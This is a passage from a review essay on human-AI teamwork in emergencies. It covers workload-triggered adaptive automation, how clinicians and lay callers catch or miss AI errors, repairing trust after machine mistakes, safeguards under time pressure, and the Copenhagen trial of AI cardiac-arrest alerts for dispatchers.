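This matters because some participants gave high or low ratings throughout. The model also had data on each person's background and personality, so it could score well partly by learning who was generally trusting. The available measures also included participants' answers, after each trial, about how much they had relied on the system, which a machine adapting during the trial would not yet have.

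The fNIRS study by Eloy and colleagues used a setup closer to a real team. Its 38 students worked in 19 pairs, with six minutes per round to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. A scripted agent also placed resources, which participants could move. In the 15 seconds before someone moved one of the agent's markers, activity in one area at the front of the brain was higher than when they left a marker alone. This difference appeared when the agent gave reasons and when it was reliable, but not in the other conditions.

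Eloy and colleagues compared average brain activity and did not test whether it could predict individual decisions. They report three significant differences, but if they compared four brain areas on two oxygen measures in four conditions, chance alone would produce one or two. They also cite an earlier experiment with a stricter test, in which software recognised suspicion with 76% accuracy in people whose data had not been used to train it. But those participants were suspicious of information from another person, which may feel different from doubting a machine.

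### From drone simulators to a repair team

Trials of the complete loop began with simulated vehicles. In the 2000s, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell used body signals and a neural network to switch on help for people operating simulated drones. The operators performed better with the help than without it. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, found a similar benefit without body sensors. Their participants supervised a drone and a ground robot, answered radio messages and watched a map for units that moved. When someone missed too many movements, the software started identifying the drone's targets for them.

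Parasuraman and colleagues compared automated target identification that came on only after a person's performance had dropped with target identification that was always on and with no automation. Both kinds of help improved awareness and reduced workload. People noticed more changes on the map and reported less workload when the help came on only after a drop in performance than when it was always on. This comparison separates the benefit of the timing from the benefit of the help itself.

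Aygun, Fu and colleagues, in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, tested the idea with two people and two simulated robots that ran autonomously, without hidden human operators. The team maintained a space station in virtual reality. When a power tube was damaged, a person had to switch it off, a robot had to repair it, and a person had to switch it back on. If they took too long, the tube broke permanently. The participants also had to mark rock formations on a map as reports came in, and both tasks came up more often as each ten-minute trial went on.

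The headset measured the participants' pupils, which widen with mental effort. Light affects pupil size much more, so the researchers first recorded how each person's pupils responded to a screen that went from black to white, and later subtracted this response from the signal. They then set each person's limit at two standard deviations above the average of their processed signal during a five-minute practice session.

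Every 30 seconds, the software checked whether either person's signal had peaked above their limit. If so, the robots spent the next 30 seconds in a helping mode. In this mode, a robot that found a damaged tube reported exactly which one it was, waited beside it and reminded the people to switch it off, but it could not discover damage elsewhere while it waited. In normal mode, it reported only the wing of the station and moved on.

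| Average per trial | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.46 | 8.54 |
| Tubes broken for good | 12.23 | 9.23 |
| Final health of the station | 37.08 | 47.92 |
| Rock formations marked correctly | 16.62 | 20.23 |
| Rock formations missed | 28.00 | 24.08 |

The first three differences are statistically reliable, but the two for the map task could be due to chance. The adaptive robots clearly helped with repairs, but it is much less clear that they helped by responding to strain. They spent 80% of the time in the helping mode and gave the tube's exact location only in that mode, although they could have given it all the time with almost no downside.

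Aygun and colleagues argue that constant help would have produced a worse result, because nobody would have learned about damage in other wings. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their robots came close to helping constantly. This may be because of the rule itself. If the signal followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of readings would exceed a limit set two standard deviations above the average. With 30 independent readings in each check, one person would cross the limit about half the time, and at least one of two people about three-quarters of the time, without any unusual strain. These figures are rough because the researchers smoothed the signal, so its readings were not independent.

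The results cover 13 of the 24 pairs who took part. Technical faults ruled out eight, and the researchers excluded another three because neither person's signal ever crossed the limit. If adaptation made no difference to those three pairs, the average gain would be about 3.3 extra repairs instead of 4.1.

### Surgery, firefighting and loss of attention

Barragan and colleagues connected their detector to a robot arm that sucked blood away while the user stitched. They compared it with manual suction, in which the user pressed a pedal to switch control from the main instruments to the suction tool. With the automatic arm, users finished in 334 seconds on average instead of 486, and their workload rating fell from 35 to 23. The participants were students, and Barragan and colleagues report eight of them in one part of the paper and ten in another.

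People changed tools about 11 times per task with manual suction and less than once with the automatic arm. Fewer tool changes might explain the whole improvement, and an arm that cleared blood whenever it appeared might have done just as well. The detector's workload index did not differ reliably between the two conditions. Barragan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the suction tool sometimes blocked the user's view, which created extra work.

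*An Adaptive Human-Robotic Interaction Architecture for Augmenting Surgery Performance* (Yang, Barragan and colleagues, 2024) tested workload-triggered suction with nine new surgical trainees. The trainees performed better and reported less workload with the suction than without it. This extends the result to people learning surgery, but the study again compares triggered help with no help.

NIST, the US standards institute, describes a project to control how much information firefighters receive while they find their way through a building. In *Cognition-driven navigation assistive system for emergency indoor wayfinding (CogDNA)*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2023) describe a system that estimates cognitive load from eye tracking and behaviour and adjusts its directions to the type of load. They tested it with 31 front-line firefighters and report that the adaptive version did better. This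 is the only one of these trials whose participants were emergency workers, though it was a proof of concept and not a test at real fires.

Adaptation can also give people more to do. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimates a controller's vigilance from EEG and eye movements and changes the level of automation to match. This addresses Endsley's concern that people stop paying attention to reliable machines. If an operator's attention was drifting, a search robot could ask them to judge the next passage.

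### Simpler triggers

Parasuraman and colleagues list several triggers for help: critical events, the person's performance, body signals, a model of the person's workload, or a combination of these. In emergency work, deadlines and direct requests could also trigger it.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Event or phase of the task | The patient's heart restarts | Designers must foresee the event, and it does not show whether people are coping |
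| Deadline | A dose is 30 seconds late | Help may come after the harm has begun |
| Performance | An operator misses two changes on a map | Some of the work must be easy to score |
| Body signals | The pupils widen | False alarms, delay and no indication of the cause |
| Model of workload | A dispatcher has eight open calls | People differ in how much they can handle |
| Direct request | A nurse says "keep time for me" | A very busy person may not think to ask |

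A simpler trigger might have worked well for the surgical robot. Its camera software already located pools of blood to aim the suction tool, so the robot could have started suction whenever a pool reached a certain size. Barragan and colleagues deliberately used the surgeon's workload as the trigger instead, but they acknowledge that their detector cannot distinguish a rise caused by bleeding from one caused by some other difficulty. The tool might therefore move in while the surgeon was struggling with a stitch and did not want another instrument in the way.

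In a resuscitation, the record of drugs and shocks already shows when a task is late, and combining it with a body signal could work better than using either alone. Suppose the nurse is overloaded 10% of the time overall, but half the time when a dose is late. If the cart uses the detector only when a dose is late, 85% of the alarms will be correct, compared with 39% under continuous monitoring. The nurse would get help later, but with far fewer false alarms.

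People can also decide whether to make the change. *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback* describes a display that shows two pilots when their workload is unbalanced and recommends moving tasks between them. Because the pilots make the decision, the machine cannot take away a task by mistake, though they have to look at the display and agree on a response when one of them is already overloaded. A trauma leader could use similar information to give the medication nurse an assistant, but only if someone noticed the information.

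To test whether body sensors are worth using, researchers would have to give every team the same kind of help and vary only what triggers it. One group of teams could receive help when the sensors indicated strain, another when a task was late, and a third all the time. A fourth could receive it at the same times as a team in the first group, regardless of their own strain. If the first group did no better than the others, the sensors would have added no benefit over a clock or constant help.

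### Consent to being monitored

The volunteers in these experiments agreed to wear sensors for an hour or two, but a nurse whose hospital introduced them would wear them on every shift, for an employer who decides on promotion. Neerincx and colleagues warn that monitoring how work is spread across a team may conflict with privacy. They point to work agreements, in which team members settle in advance what information they share and how much the machine may do alone.

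For a resuscitation team, such an agreement could restrict the system to estimating current workload and require it to delete the estimate after each case. It could also bar managers from using the data in appraisals and specify who can see the estimate during the case. The display for pilots necessarily shows one pilot when the other is struggling. Some colleagues would welcome that, but a junior doctor being assessed by the team leader might not.

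Estimates of trust are even more sensitive. A hospital could use them to identify nurses who doubt its software and treat those nurses as obstructive, even if their doubts were justified. Designs that depend on personal profiles raise a similar problem. The firefighter project described by NIST builds an "information personality" for each person, a profile of how they prefer to take in information. A fire service could also use these profiles to assign jobs.

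Consent to wearing sensors means little if the team cannot work properly when someone refuses, so the machine needs another trigger for adapting to that person, such as a late task or a spoken request. Microphones are harder to make optional because they also record patients and relatives, who may be unable to consent. The drug record raises fewer of these problems because the hospital must already keep it.

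## Who catches the mistake when the machine misjudges

If a cart wrongly classifies a nurse as overloaded, it may hold back a message the nurse needs. The cart cannot detect the mistake from the same faulty reading, so a person, another machine or a limit that designers set beforehand has to catch it. How well each works depends on what the cart got wrong and how much time there is to notice.

### What a machine can get wrong

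| What goes wrong | Example | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Someone enters a child's weight in pounds as kilograms | Anyone who can see the child and knows roughly what the number should be |
| The reading of the patient or scene | Software treats a heart attack as indigestion | A clinician who has examined the patient |
| The moment | A correct reminder arrives while the nurse is drawing up another drug | The nurse, who may be too busy to object |
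| The understanding of the person | A nurse asks for one drug and the cart lights the drawer for another | The nurse, on opening the drawer |

A more capable model can still go wrong when its data are wrong. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, researchers simulated patients whose own biases distorted their accounts of their illness, and the diagnostic accuracy of six language models fell markedly. When the simulated patients gave straightforward accounts, accuracy stayed within six percentage points of the models' scores on written cases, so conversation alone did not cause the drop. Misleading accounts may fool doctors too, but the researchers did not test doctors.

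The person receiving the machine's output can often tell quickly when it acts at the wrong time or misunderstands a request, because they can see or hear the problem. A misjudgment of the patient's condition is harder to spot because the resulting advice can look reasonable.

### Triage that settles on the first complaint

In most US emergency departments, a triage nurse asks why the patient has come, measures vital signs, takes a short history and assigns a level of urgency from 1 (needs life-saving treatment at once) to 5 (least urgent). Earlier tests of language models usually gave them the finished record of this interview. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead revealed the conversation to the models bit by bit.

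The researchers tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 425 conversations that software had generated from hospital records and 50 that two emergency clinicians had written. Each model assigned a level after the first four turns, which contain the main complaint, and again at four later points up to the end. They scored agreement with the correct levels on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large misses count more than small ones.

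With the finished record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. With the conversation, they scored lower at every point, and giving them more of it did not reliably help. Here the models, rather than the doctor, anchored on early information. Deleting the first four turns changed their scores by up to 0.21, whereas deleting the later turns made almost no difference.

A patient might first report feeling sick and tired, then later mention that a pain in the chest has spread to the jaw. A nurse would move this patient up the queue, but an anchored model might not, even if it could list the jaw pain as a warning sign. Claude and GPT picked out such signs from the later turns. But in the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could read, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on, typically by a factor of two to six.

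Srirag and colleagues also let the models and three expert clinicians choose when to commit to a level on 50 of the generated conversations. The clinicians tended to wait for later turns and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. Most models committed earlier, and the best model scored 0.295. The conversations therefore contained enough information for a good decision. They may have been clearer than real ones, though, because the software that wrote them started from cases with a known level. Nobody had a deadline, so the test does not measure how well clinicians would do if a full waiting room forced them to commit early.

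Every model rated some level 1 patients as less urgent than they were. Hospital staff often recognise such patients on sight, and an unresponsive patient cannot complete a 20-turn interview. This mistake would be more dangerous on the telephone or at a self-service kiosk, where nobody can see the patient. Newer models may be better at using later evidence, although asking these six to reason step by step before answering did not help most of them.

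### Intensive-care doctors and unsafe doses

A nurse who conducts the interview also hears about the jaw pain and can overrule the software. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts overrule dangerous advice. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a manikin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for 228 trials in all. For each patient, the doctor chose the next hour's doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure.

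After the doctor had stated these doses, a screen showed an AI's recommendation. The researchers had invented the recommendations, and two of the six that each doctor saw were unsafe. The doctor could then change the doses, and finally said whether they would stop a system that was about to give the AI's recommended doses automatically.

The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues also give a figure of 92% for the unsafe ones, which counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion, because the senior would most likely have rejected the advice. That is plausible, but doctors wanted a senior's opinion in 40% of trials before they had seen any advice, so the request does not always mean they had noticed something wrong.

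Conditions were also favourable for the doctors. They had no time pressure. The unsafe doses were extreme, such as a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could make doctors look better at stopping bad advice than they are. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so the doctors had more reason to stay alert than they would with a machine that was nearly always right. They would probably have caught fewer unsafe doses if they had had ten seconds to decide and the doses had been only moderately wrong.

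Stopping a machine from acting does not remove its influence. After unsafe advice, the doctors' own noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The weight of advice, meaning how far doctors moved towards the recommendation as a fraction of the gap, did not differ reliably between the two. But unsafe advice was further from what the doctors had planned, so the same weight moved them further. A doctor who plans a dose of 0.10 and moves a fifth of the way towards the advice ends up at 0.11 if the machine recommends 0.15, but at 0.18 if it recommends 0.50. That doctor might refuse to let the machine give 0.50 and still prescribe almost twice the planned dose. The doctors who moved furthest tended to ask for a second opinion, which would have given someone else a chance to notice the mistake.

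### Explanations that drew little extra attention

The screen showed the AI's recommendation with four kinds of explanation at once: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how it would change the patient's risk of death, which five pieces of data had mattered most, and which three past cases had most influenced the AI. In theory, a doctor who doubts a dose can use them to find any flaw in the AI's reasoning.

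Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, examined where the doctors looked, using data from the 19 whose eyes the tracking glasses could follow. Their gaze rested on the AI's screen an average of 962 times per patient when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75. That second difference could be due to chance, and the sample was too small to tell. The doctors did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient noticeably more often after unsafe advice.

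They may not have needed to, since someone who knows the usual range for noradrenaline can reject an extreme dose by looking at the number. The finding therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless when an error is subtle, which is when a doctor would most need one.

Doctors' own opinions may not reliably show whether explanations help them. Doctors in the study rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of the four kinds did not match how much they had looked at each. During a resuscitation, reading takes time away from treating the patient, so a hospital would want evidence that an explanation helps people catch errors before displaying it.

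### What happens over a thousand recommendations

The stopping rates mean something different when unsafe advice is rare. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 5% of them unsafe, and doctors stop safe and unsafe recommendations at the same rates as in the simulation.

| Recommendation | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | about 41 or 42 | about 8 or 9 | 50 |
| Safe | about 276 | about 674 | 950 |

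With doctors checking, just over 1% of the recommendations that went ahead would be unsafe, down from 5%. But the doctors would also stop more than six safe recommendations for every unsafe one they stopped. These figures are only illustrative, because doctors who rarely saw a bad recommendation might behave differently. They might become less watchful, as Endsley's automation conundrum predicts, or learn to trust the good recommendations and stop fewer of them.

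Rejecting a safe recommendation is not necessarily a mistake, because no one knows the ideal dose for an individual patient with sepsis and the doctor's own choice may be just as good. The main loss is any benefit the AI's recommendation would have brought. Checking also takes time. The doctors in the eye-tracking group spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each simulated patient, including their own assessment. Intensive-care staff already spend much of that time on their patients, but an ambulance dispatcher could not give each call five extra minutes.

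### Callers who could not tell good instructions from bad

People without medical training had a much harder time in a simulated emergency call. For *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 students and staff at a US university who had no formal first-aid training. Each entered a cubicle where a manikin was losing fake blood from a deep shoulder wound. A telephone rang, and ChatGPT answered as the emergency call taker, with no hidden person writing its replies. The sessions took place in early 2024 and used a version of ChatGPT that is now old. Participants had no fixed deadline, but the wound kept bleeding.

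To stop the bleeding, the caller had to cover the wound with cloth or gauze, press firmly and keep pressing. Trained evaluators judged that 20 of the 25 callers did not do this properly. ChatGPT's instructions varied from one caller to the next.

| Instruction | Callers who received it |
|---|---|
| Apply pressure | 96% |
| Use a cloth or gauze | 92% |
| Keep up the pressure | 72% |
| Move the victim or a body part | 52% |
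| Assess the bleeding | 48% |
| Use a tourniquet | 20% |
| Pack the wound | 4% |

Moving the victim, applying a tourniquet or packing the wound can do harm in the wrong situation. ChatGPT also missed important information. When it asked one caller whether the victim was conscious and breathing, the caller answered no. ChatGPT moved on to the wound without asking which of the two was missing or mentioning resuscitation. A few turns later, it told the caller to stay on the line until help arrived, and then said goodbye.

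Callers who failed trusted ChatGPT about as much as those who succeeded, averaging 18.6 and 18.0 on a scale from 5 to 25. The caller who gave the best first aid rated it only 14, while one of those who gave the worst rated it 25. The successful group had only five people, so a modest difference in trust could have gone undetected. But there is no sign that the callers who were doing badly realised it.

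Bad instructions do not explain all the failures. ChatGPT told 95% of the unsuccessful callers to use a cloth, compared with 80% of the successful ones. Some people evidently heard the right instruction but did not carry it out well. ChatGPT could not see their hands, and a human call taker could not have either. The experiment by Grace and colleagues had no comparison group with a human call taker or with no help, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone's first aid worse.

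### Why the doctors caught more

The doctors could compare the machine's advice with the usual doses and with the dose they had already committed to for this patient, so an extreme recommendation stood out. The callers could make neither comparison. One said that ChatGPT had confirmed what they suspected was right, but most had to judge its advice by whether it sounded clear and calm. They also took the role of someone receiving orders, never giving ChatGPT an instruction and asking a question in only 11% of their turns.

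Expertise alone does not seem to be enough to catch a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. A wrong category on a mammogram is much harder to recognise than a wildly excessive dose. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a machine when its answer is hard to verify.

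Forming a judgement before seeing an AI's suggestion may give people some protection against its mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors saw an AI's suggestions while they were still talking to the patient. When the suggestion was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Among doctors who did not see the AI's suggestions, the first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). Many of the doctors who matched the AI's mistake would therefore probably have made it without the AI, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. But the gap is consistent with the experiments on hurried laypeople, who followed more bad advice when they saw it before answering.

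The doctors and callers also differed in too many other ways for a comparison to identify the cause. To separate the effect of expertise from that of judging first, researchers could ask some untrained callers what they would do before the AI gives any instructions, and show some intensive-care doctors the AI's dose before they choose their own. The advice would need to include moderate errors as well as extreme ones.

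### When the crash cart gets it wrong

A machine that makes a mistake can sometimes help correct it. Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026), in *RFM-HRI*, made a robotic crash cart fail on purpose while 41 people fetched items from its drawers. Twelve were nurses or doctors in training, and the rest had no clinical expertise. An operator secretly controlled the cart, and there was no emergency.

| Failure | What the cart did | Most common feelings | When the person can tell |
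|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Said "Open the drawer" without a number | Confusion, annoyance | At once |
| Timing | Waited three seconds before answering | Frustration, confusion | At once |
| Comprehension | Said it had not understood the request | Confusion, annoyance | At once |
| Search | Named and lit the wrong drawer | Confusion, annoyance | After opening the drawer |

People became less confused and more frustrated as the trials went on. In the first trial, 45% reported confusion as their main feeling. By the fourth, frustration had risen to 28%. A confused nurse may wait for an explanation from the cart, but a frustrated one may stop using it.

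Afterwards, participants chose one or more repairs they would have liked. Across 153 failures, they most often wanted the cart to ask them to repeat or clarify the request (74 mentions) or to admit the mistake and correct itself (59). Less often, they wanted it to name the right drawer (45), explain what was going on (42), check that it had understood (42) or start the search again step by step (41). Batra and colleagues found no reliable difference in preferences between types of failure, although they write in their conclusion that preferences varied.

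These are preferences, and nobody tested whether the repairs would have helped people find anything sooner. Spoken repairs were the most popular overall, but the survey given to earlier participants offered only spoken ones. Time pressure would also change the ranking. "Drawer four" takes about a second to say and solves the problem, while an apology with an explanation could take five. During a cardiac arrest, the cart should give the drawer number and apologize later.

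A repair also depends on the cart detecting its own failure. It can easily detect that it could not interpret a request, but if it lights the wrong drawer, it will record a successful search. In *REPAIR-Bench*, Pioldi, Batra and colleagues (2026) trained software to detect failures from users' faces and head movements. On people outside its training data, it scored 0.80 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Its estimate of when the failure happened was typically off by about three seconds, as long as the delay that had frustrated people in the timing trials.

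The researchers left out speech to see how much faces alone reveal. In practice, a nurse who opens the wrong drawer can say "wrong drawer", and a cart that responded to those words would not need to read the nurse's face.

### Trust after an error

Researchers have studied trust repair, meaning how a machine can regain people's trust after letting them down. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, each player called the robot to a fire that needed both of them, and it did not come for 30 seconds. The player could not see that it was helping someone out of the building. Half the players received the message "I'm busy", and the others read that the robot first had to help someone evacuate.

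| Average trust (1 to 10) | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the immediate loss of trust, but trust recovered much more fully with it once the robot was helping again. A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, showed hardly any difference. Trust fell by 6.4 points out of 100 without the explanation and 5.8 with it. The robot had made no mistake. It had a good reason that the player did not know, so telling the player made their trust more accurate as well as higher.

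After a real error, the same kind of message could restore unwarranted trust. A sharp fall in trust is often reasonable. Suppose a rescuer thinks a robot is equally likely to be sound, with errors in 5% of tasks, or faulty, with errors in 40%. After one error, the odds are eight to one that it is faulty. Five successes in a row would then make it slightly more likely than not that the robot is sound. If the robot instead failed its first three tasks, the odds would be 512 to one that it is faulty, and no apology should change the rescuer's mind.

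Esterwood and Robert found something similar in people's actual reactions. After a robot committed three violations, apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore its trustworthiness in people's eyes, according to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026). Webb and colleagues suggest that the repeated failures may not have left enough time for trust to recover. But fully restoring trust in a robot that kept failing would have endangered the people using it.

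Apologies also seem to repair some beliefs about a robot better than others. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot doing construction-style tasks made a scripted mistake and then apologised. People's opinion of its communication recovered strongly, but their belief in its competence recovered only partly. This is sensible, because an apology is weaker evidence of skill than of courtesy.

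Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue for a different goal. They want a team to have enough trust for the task at hand, which they call satisficing trust, and not necessarily as much as it had before the error. There are then three ways to close a gap between trust and the task:

1. Raise trust, for example with an explanation or a run of successful work.
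2. Lower it when the robot is about to meet something beyond its abilities, for example with a timely warning.
3. Reduce the amount of trust the task requires, by giving a person more control.

The team would agree before the mission on when a machine must hand control to a person after a mistake. A slow robot mapping an empty building could keep working alone, because another mistake would do little harm. An unreliable drone near civilians would have to hand over control.

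This is a better goal than repair alone because it leaves room for trust that stays low for good reason. But no one has tested the whole framework, and the robot would have to estimate people's trust from their behaviour. Webb and Hunt suggest that a robot could treat closer monitoring and more frequent overrides as signs that it has lost someone's trust and should try to repair it. But if the operator overrides the robot because it is wrong, the robot should hand over the task, and reassurance would only get in the way. Participants may also be less flexible than the framework assumes. After two robots stopped responding during a simulated search in an earlier experiment by Webb's group, one participant said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." The opposite can also happen, as when people followed the evacuation robot through smoke after watching it fail.

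### Safeguards and the time they need

A doctor setting a sepsis patient's dose for the next hour can usually spare a few minutes to check it, but a nurse giving epinephrine during a cardiac arrest has seconds, so the same safeguard can work in one case and fail in the other.

| Safeguard | Sepsis dose for the next hour | Drug during a cardiac arrest | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine states its uncertainty | Time to reconsider the case | Time for one word or a colour | Errors the machine makes with confidence |
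| A second model checks the first | Yes | Yes | Errors that both models make |
| A senior colleague checks | Yes, if one is free | Only if already in the room | Errors the senior has no time to examine |
| A fixed limit on what the machine may do | Yes | Yes | Errors inside the limit |
| A safe fallback | Yes, the doctor chooses the dose | Yes, if the team has practised without the machine | Errors that nobody detects |

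Stating uncertainty is quick, and Grace and colleagues suggest that an AI call taker could warn callers when it has only partial information. Such warnings help only if the machine is less confident when it is wrong. The open triage models gave the correct level a lower probability as the evidence built up, so a confidence score from such a model could steer a nurse away from the right answer. A hospital would have to check on its own cases whether low confidence goes with errors.

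A second model can answer in seconds, but it adds little if it makes the same mistakes. Two models that each miss 20% of urgent patients will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same patients. Srirag and colleagues found that the six models agreed with one another more than with the correct answer, and that a majority vote among them got worse after the opening turns of the clinician-written conversations. A check that uses different evidence, such as comparing a child's recorded weight with their age, would be less likely to share the model's error.

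Senior colleagues bring independent judgement, but they need to be available. In the intensive-care simulation, doctors asked for a senior's opinion after 57% of unsafe recommendations and 36% of safe ones. Over the 1,000 recommendations in the earlier example, that comes to about 370 requests, 29 of them about unsafe advice. This would not add to the seniors' workload, since the doctors had wanted help with 40% of patients before seeing the AI's advice. A colleague can also make things worse. When the nurse in the simulation argued for an unsafe recommendation, two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave way and accepted it.

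US regulators question whether clinicians can check software's advice under time pressure. Software that advises clinicians can escape regulation as a medical device only if, among other things, they can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies this rule. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the agency's position is that software for time-critical decisions might not allow such a review. The agency has not said which decisions count as time-critical, so it is unclear whether hourly decisions about sepsis doses would.

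A limit on the machine's authority takes no time during the emergency because people set it beforehand. It works even when nobody is watching or has time to use a veto. For example, an infusion pump could refuse any noradrenaline rate above a ceiling, whether a person or a machine requested it. This would stop many of the extreme overdoses in the intensive-care simulation, including some the doctors would have let through. It would not stop a dose that was twice what the patient needed but still under the ceiling. It could also block a correct dose for an unusual patient, so a doctor would need a way to override it.

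The limit can also tighten after mistakes. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* recommends that after repeated errors, even as few as two, a robot start checking its work, ask a person to confirm, or take a safer course. For the crash cart, the safer course is to go quiet and let the team find the drawer by the label on the front, which they can do provided they still practise with an ordinary cart.

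An AI call taker needs a fallback that works for untrained callers. It could pass the call to a human, but in a disaster every human call taker may be busy. While the caller waits, the system could play short instructions, written and tested by experts, to cover the wound, press hard and not let go. Some callers would still press too lightly, but all of them would hear that they had to keep pressing. ChatGPT gave that instruction to only 72% of callers.

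## What has happened in real emergency services, hospitals and disasters

The callers in the ChatGPT experiment were treating a manikin. Researchers in Copenhagen have run a randomised trial of software that listens to real emergency calls, and Seattle's fire department has used similar software on live medical calls since 2023. The Copenhagen trial gives the clearest evidence of how much a machine's accuracy benefits patients.

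### A cardiac arrest alert in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops at home, a dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says and then talk the caller through chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software could help Copenhagen's medical dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. The dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training, and the service takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year.

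The software turned the conversation into text and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. Once the probability passed a set threshold, it could show a prominent alert on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher could ignore the alert, or accept it and immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor. The software gave no reasons for its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*

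The trial ran for 16 months from September 2018. Whenever the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or only recorded when it would have appeared. A dispatcher who saw no alert couldn't tell whether the software had detected nothing or the alert had been withheld.

Judged alone, the software caught more arrests than the dispatchers but raised many more false alarms.

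| Across 169,049 calls | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Share of other calls correctly ruled out | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

As with the overload detector discussed earlier, the software's figure in the last row is low because the event it detects is rare. Only 1,110 of the calls involved an arrest that the trial counted, and false alarms on 2.6% of the rest add up to more than 4,000.

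Showing the alerts made little difference to what dispatchers did.

| Confirmed arrests that the software had flagged | Alert shown (318) | Alert hidden (336) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

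Any of these differences could be due to chance. The counts are compatible with the alert making recognition anywhere from about two percentage points worse to seven points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

The trial also had less room to show an improvement than its designers expected. They had planned for a gain of ten percentage points, because the software had outperformed dispatchers by that much in an earlier study. But dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial without seeing an alert, which left at most 9.5 points to gain. The trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and callers may have described these more clearly than the ones it missed. The same dispatchers also handled calls in both groups, so they could have learned from the alerts they saw and done better when the alerts were hidden.

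### Why a more accurate machine changed so little

Blomberg and colleagues calculate that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests if they had seen and followed every alert. Of these, 32 were in the group where dispatchers were not shown the alerts. Dispatchers missed the other 22 even though an alert was on the screen.

Their scepticism is understandable, because 2,122 of the 2,581 alerts assigned to be shown were false, or about five false alarms for every real arrest. Acting on every alert in both groups would have meant sending 1,519 additional full emergency responses, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. A service with spare ambulances might accept this, but in a busy city some of those ambulances would reach other patients late.

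The alert also came late in the dispatcher's reasoning, on average about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. When the computer hid the alert, the average time between the alert and recognition was 22 seconds. Many dispatchers were probably already asking whether the patient was awake and breathing when the alert appeared, and seeing it did not make them finish any sooner. Similarly, many of the trauma clinicians in the experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues had settled on an answer before the recommendation reached them.

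More patients missed out at the next step, when dispatchers give callers compression instructions. In the group with alerts, dispatchers recognised 296 arrests but started instructions in only 206, so in at least 90 recognised arrests the caller got none. In 17 calls the caller could not reach the patient. An alert that names the diagnosis does not help in the remaining cases, whatever their causes. Software might do more good if it helped the dispatcher get a frightened caller to switch on the speaker, put down the phone and start compressions.

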